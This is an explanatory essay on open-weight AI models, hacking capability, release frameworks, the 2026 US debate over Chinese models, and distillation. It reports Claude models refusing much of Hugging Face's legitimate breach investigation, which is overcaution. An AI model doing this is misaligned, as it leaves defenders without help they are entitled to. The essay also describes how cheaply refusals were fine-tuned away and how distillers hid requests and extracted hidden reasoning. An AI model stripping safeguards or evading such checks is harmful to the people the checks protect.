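| Seven months (the longest hacking gap) | 213 | Day 106 |

The first Glasswing partners had roughly five weeks in which their discoveries could do this much good. The 150 organisations that Anthropic invited on 2 June had about 87 days until Z.ai published its weights, so even a flaw they found on the first day came too late to do as much good. The head start would have to last 417 days, or nearly 14 months, to make 92 percent of systems safe.

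These are old averages for very different products, and the real times could be shorter or longer. Large companies update browsers and phones much faster than this, and AI can now write many of the repairs. But 10,000 serious flaws in two months is far more than developers were used to, and somebody has to check each repair before it goes to millions of users. The danger grows gradually once an open model catches up, because GLM-5.3 may miss flaws that Mythos found, and criminals need time to learn to use it.

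A head start is also most useful before a patch comes out. Once a developer publishes one, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong, and GLM-5.3-Flash needed only eight hours and about $20 to build an attack on a known flaw. Many organisations have not installed the patch by then. Installing patches in a week instead of two months would probably protect them more than keeping the model secret for another two months.

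### Whether available models already match Mythos

Restricting Mythos would have had no benefit if people could have done the same work with models they already had. The security company Aisle claimed that they could. Gizmodo reports that Aisle tested several small open models and found the same flaws that Anthropic had highlighted when it announced Mythos, including some that people had overlooked for decades. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also noted that other models found many of the same flaws. In June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Aisle said that its own system of AI agents was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

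A test on flaws Anthropic had already announced cannot show that the small models would have found them first. The tester knows there is something to find and can recognise the right answer among many false alarms. Aisle also sells a competing product, so its claims need the same caution as Anthropic's. Cloudflare's remark is better evidence, at least about finding flaws.

Combining models can help because they fail on different problems. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested two open models on ten simulated break-ins. On its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together did better than either alone. For example, if one model can solve problems 1 to 6 and a weaker one can solve 5 to 8, someone who runs both can solve all eight. If the weaker model could solve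 only problems 3 to 6, running it too would add cost without solving any more problems.

Lebovic's experiment shows that combinations make open models more capable, but not that they match Mythos. Reports that summer also disagreed over whether GLM-5.2 matched Mythos. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, announced that it had done so at finding flaws. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), independent tests supported a claim about assisted security analysis, but not broad equality in building exploits or finding unknown flaws unaided.

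eWeek's reading fits the later numbers better. All the recent models in Z.ai's table score between 77 and 85 percent on CyberGym, so restricting one of them denies attackers little help in finding known kinds of flaw. Building exploits was different until August. GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's 100 open source tasks and Mythos Preview scored six, and combining models that all fail a task leaves it unsolved. A clever system of agents around those models might have done better than one model working alone, and Anthropic's test cannot rule that out. But nobody has shown in a shared test that such a system equalled Mythos at exploits between April and August. After GLM-5.3 came out, one downloadable model was close enough to Mythos Preview that attackers no longer needed a combination.

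### Green, yellow and red releases

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework intended to decide such cases by rule. In it, Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can to reduce it.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
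| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures | Releases in stages, offers an API, or gives access to vetted people |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a set limit in a field such as hacking or biology | Suspends or postpones the release |

To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can cope. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who change nothing to groups with resources like the developer's own, and stress that the skilled groups can supply altered models to the others. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in training. GLM-5.3 is a good example of why, since it gained an unexpected skill while using an old base model.

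Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in practice, but it is an awkward one. Z.ai treated the model as yellow on 14 August and as green about two weeks later, when it published the weights. This is consistent only if the risk fell in between or the tests showed that it was lower than Z.ai had feared. Repairs to some of the 2,436 flaws would have reduced the risk a little. Stronger refusals would not have reduced it much, given how cheaply Anthropic removed them, and the green zone requires that even a maliciously altered version be acceptable. Z.ai's model card gives hacking scores for the released model but not for a version altered in this way. OpenAI tested such a version of gpt-oss before releasing that model.

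The yellow zone has its own weakness because it also allows controlled downloads for approved users, and Meta's LLaMA leaked under that arrangement.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs outside audits and continuous monitoring, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures. GLM-5.3 was four to seven months behind, and it is unclear whether that counts as "well below". A model can also move into a lighter category because closed models have improved, even though its ability to attack a hospital's computers has not changed. The red limits are meant to prevent this, since they apply regardless of what other models can do. However, Tse and colleagues leave the final placement to a holistic judgment, as OpenAI at first told METR it did with gpt-oss.

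They also accept that the same model may be tolerable for a society with good defences and too dangerous for one without them. A company that sells access could respond by opening its service country by country. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 for everyone at once, and Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month. A developer that follows the framework and releases a model this way would have to set its limits for the least prepared society that copies can reach.

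## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, set off a debate among officials in Washington in the summer of 2026 over whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of that summer.

Moonshot launched K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building web pages. K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text overall. On Moonshot's own tests, it trailed the best closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, a typical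 task cost about $0.94, close to the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and about half that of Claude Opus 4.8. But with the weights, any company with enough hardware would soon be able to run K3 itself.

Many American companies already used Chinese models. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2026) named Airbnb's chatbot, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor's coding agent, which was based on Kimi. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The estimate seems high, since closed models handled about four-fifths of the text on OpenRouter in 2025, though a start-up can use both open and closed models.

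According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped them all. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

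### The letter of 24 July

Technology companies answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 by 2 August, including Amazon.

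The signatories made five main arguments:

- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems.
- Open weights create competition among developers, and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications.
- Customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.
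- Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses.
- A few closed models would be single points of failure, because they can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response, and asked the government to fund shared computing power, data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

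Two events that summer supported their case. The first was the government's June order restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. This reliance on one provider is what the signatories meant by a single point of failure, since a business with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

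The second event came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. This is a good example of a defender needing an open model, although a closed model without those refusals might have worked as well if it were offered to vetted defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Hugging Face would have needed approval before the break-in, however.

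### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks it does not matter whether such a model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, but argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

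He proposed three measures instead:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei reasons that China makes too few chips of its own to build better models than America's.
2. The government should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a company build a better model than its supply of chips would otherwise allow.
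3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first measure went against recent policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department had stopped presuming it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and begun reviewing applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

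### What evidence could settle

Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a ban, accept that open weights widen access and give customers control, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Amodei mainly disputes the claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

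Researchers can test the first claim by checking whether safeguards that outsiders develop on open models survive further training. The results so far are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering training data supports the signatories because it required full control of the models. However, they did not test the method against a well-funded attacker.

Whether the second claim holds probably depends on the field. The signatories write about software, while Amodei's counterexample is a biological virus, and Shevlane and Dafoe had already explained why defenders do much worse against viruses. For software, researchers could compare the flaws defenders fixed using each new open model with the attacks criminals carried out using it, though victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. For biology, nobody wants to wait for an attack to settle the question, so researchers have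 to rely instead on tests of what a novice can do with a model's help.

The two sides also disagree about what to do until better data exist. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, argues that powerful open models should be legal by default and that restrictions need confident evidence of harm. Amodei wants models tested before release. But the essay accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release, with the developer documenting its decision, so the two positions are closer than they look.

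Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so it will fail before a closed model with the same abilities. Equal rules for open and closed models could therefore restrict open ones near the frontier. That restriction may be justified, but the signatories would have reason to call it premature.

Testing also has to be international to work. If only American law required it, Moonshot could publish an untested model in Beijing and anyone could download it. Amodei accepts this, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

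### Who stood to gain

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. Cheaper models of similar quality threaten that value. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never his goal.

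His own measures would help Anthropic too. Chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation would protect its product. Anthropic could also afford mandatory tests more easily than a smaller rival just above the threshold. But the tests would apply to Claude as well, and Anthropic had just seen how much a government could disrupt its business.

The signatories had as much at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. The letter does not discuss limits on chip exports, the measure Amodei put first, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. According to Cotton, Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative for one of its Copilot products. Google and OpenAI could sign without promising to release anything.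 Artzi discloses that he works for Google DeepMind and, as a Cornell professor, relies on open models for his research.

What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in private is less clear. The New York Times, which has its own interest because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, reported that both companies pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, because a company can lobby for chip controls and action against distillation without seeking a ban on open weights. An unnamed source made a more damaging claim to Axios, that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories.

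Each side would make money from its own proposals, so financial interest doesn't show which side is right. That interest is a reason to give more weight to tests by government institutes and academics than to either side's predictions.

### How far distillation explains China's progress

Stopping distillation would restore much of the American lead if Chinese companies owe most of their progress to American models; otherwise, it would mainly inconvenience customers. There is better evidence of how much copying took place than of how much it contributed to Chinese companies' progress.

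In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three American security agencies named the same companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. The agencies described requests sent through resellers to hide their origin, and prompts asking a model to narrate the reasoning its developer keeps hidden. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than saying it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

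This copying happens after the initial training on text, when a company collects good answers to a wide range of tasks, perhaps from a stronger model, and trains its own model to imitate them. This can quickly give the model a skill it lacked, such as setting out the steps of a physics problem. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training algorithm reinforces whatever worked. The model has to produce these attempts itself, so copied answers cannot replace them, and producing them takes most of the computing power at this stage.

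Nathan Lambert examined Anthropic's figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert considered DeepSeek's total too small to matter. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, Moonshot collected 34 to 85 billion tokens, roughly two to four times the 20 billion used for the imitation stage of Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build. That is enough to improve a model noticeably. Anthropic's figures include only the exchanges it detected on Claude.

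Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable for K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation contributes less as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. The head of Arena told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it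 one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months of work on particular skills and partly makes up for the chips they cannot buy. It does not explain how they run reinforcement learning on models as large as K3, which requires their own engineering. Amodei claims that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but can never close the gap completely. Lambert doubts the second part of this claim, because a smaller Claude model that Anthropic had trained partly on a larger one's output was at one time better than the larger model.

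*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's October statement that new defences had cut the reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. These measures may provide a cleaner test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would suggest distillation was more important than Lambert thinks. The test is imperfect, because distillers can move to less protected American services and their supply of chips may also change.

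Defences against distillation can also harm honest users. The security agencies suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse results without knowing why.

The signatories of the July letter want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from misappropriation, since companies routinely train small models on the output of their own large ones. Western companies also train on the output of Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. This was legal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using GPT or Claude in the same way.

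### Concentrated power and authoritarian states

The essay in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies need AI for almost everything and must rent it from a few companies. These users could not inspect or adapt the model, or keep it if the terms changed. Brookings adds that a few dominant companies could shape regulation to keep newcomers out.

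Open weights only partly solve this. The essay concedes that the few companies able to train frontier models may eventually stop giving them away. Hardware is expensive, so most people would still rent access, but they could choose among many hosts for the same model, and no single company could withdraw it.

By July 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese. Artzi suspects that state subsidies support them, though he says the Chinese system is too opaque to be sure. An American company that switches from Claude to Kimi stops depending on one powerful supplier but then relies on Chinese industrial policy for its next upgrade. Cotton wanted to ban government contractors from using Chinese models and to support American open ones. Brookings opposes a general ban and compares it to the tariffs that shut Chinese electric cars out of the United States and left American buyers with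 higher prices and less choice.

The main counterargument is that openness also arms authoritarian states. The strength of this argument depends on who developed the model. An American company that publishes its best weights makes them available to China's army, which a closed developer could refuse to serve. Refusal doesn't fully prevent military use, although having a model's output is worth less than having the model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

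The Chinese government could already obtain a Chinese company's weights, so it gains nothing when the company publishes them. Governments that cannot build such a model do gain, and some will use it for surveillance. Banning American businesses from using the model would not prevent that. So the counterargument is a weak reason to restrict Kimi K3. It is strongest against publishing the best American models, which none of the leading American companies was doing.

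Democratic governments can also want to use AI in ways its makers oppose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company, but a judge blocked that decision in March. The developer of an open-weight model could not have enforced such limits, because the Pentagon would already have had a copy. Keeping the model closed protected people from state power in this case, but only because Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer.

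### What became of the American proposals

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The export rules of January 2025 likewise left open weights unrestricted but covered those of the most advanced closed models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration stopped enforcing those rules and encouraged open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

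A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary government review of new models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the review's framework, which the White House did not plan to publish, states that it does not restrict open models after their release. The harshest American restriction of the year therefore fell on Anthropic's closed models, which the government could restrict by acting on one company.

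The proposals against Chinese models had made little progress by mid-October:

| Proposal | Intended effect | Position by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Effectively cut off American access without a licence | A committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the administration held off |
| Executive order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability | Dropped in 2025 |
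| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers | Remove the easiest way to use the models | Discussed in July 2026, then shelved |
| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Stop the Defense Department using models from ten or more Chinese companies | Not yet law |

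The US administration was wary of raising tensions with China when it held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The Decoder reports that officials changed course in July after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

The two bills in Congress would affect more than government offices. Zhou reports that the Senate's text also covers "derivative models", including those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning or distillation. A contractor would have to find out which models each of its coding tools was derived from, and few companies disclose that. It is unclear whether a model like Inkling, whose training used Kimi's output in one stage, would count.

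### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Guidelines from July 2025 generally apply these duties to models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open source licence, along with information about its design and use, do not have to prepare the technical documents that others must give to regulators and businesses building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

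The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they plan to give it away. The exemption also requires a licence without significant restrictions on use, so Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify because of its terms for large businesses. The essay in AI Frontiers argues that compute thresholds like the Act's put open developers at a disadvantage near the frontier, because they have less control over what others do with their models.

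China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights at any time. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the risk of K3 or its predecessors unacceptable. Open release wins Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and it puts pressure on American companies' high prices. It also suits companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that dissidents using open models would change Beijing's mind, because the state watches the Chinese internet so closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster takes this to mean that the government has yet to strike a balance between them.

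On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so people could keep using the K3 weights. New open source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which would let officials hold back one model without ending open release in general. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An American company that builds on Kimi could therefore lose access to the next version if either the Chinese or the US government restricts it.
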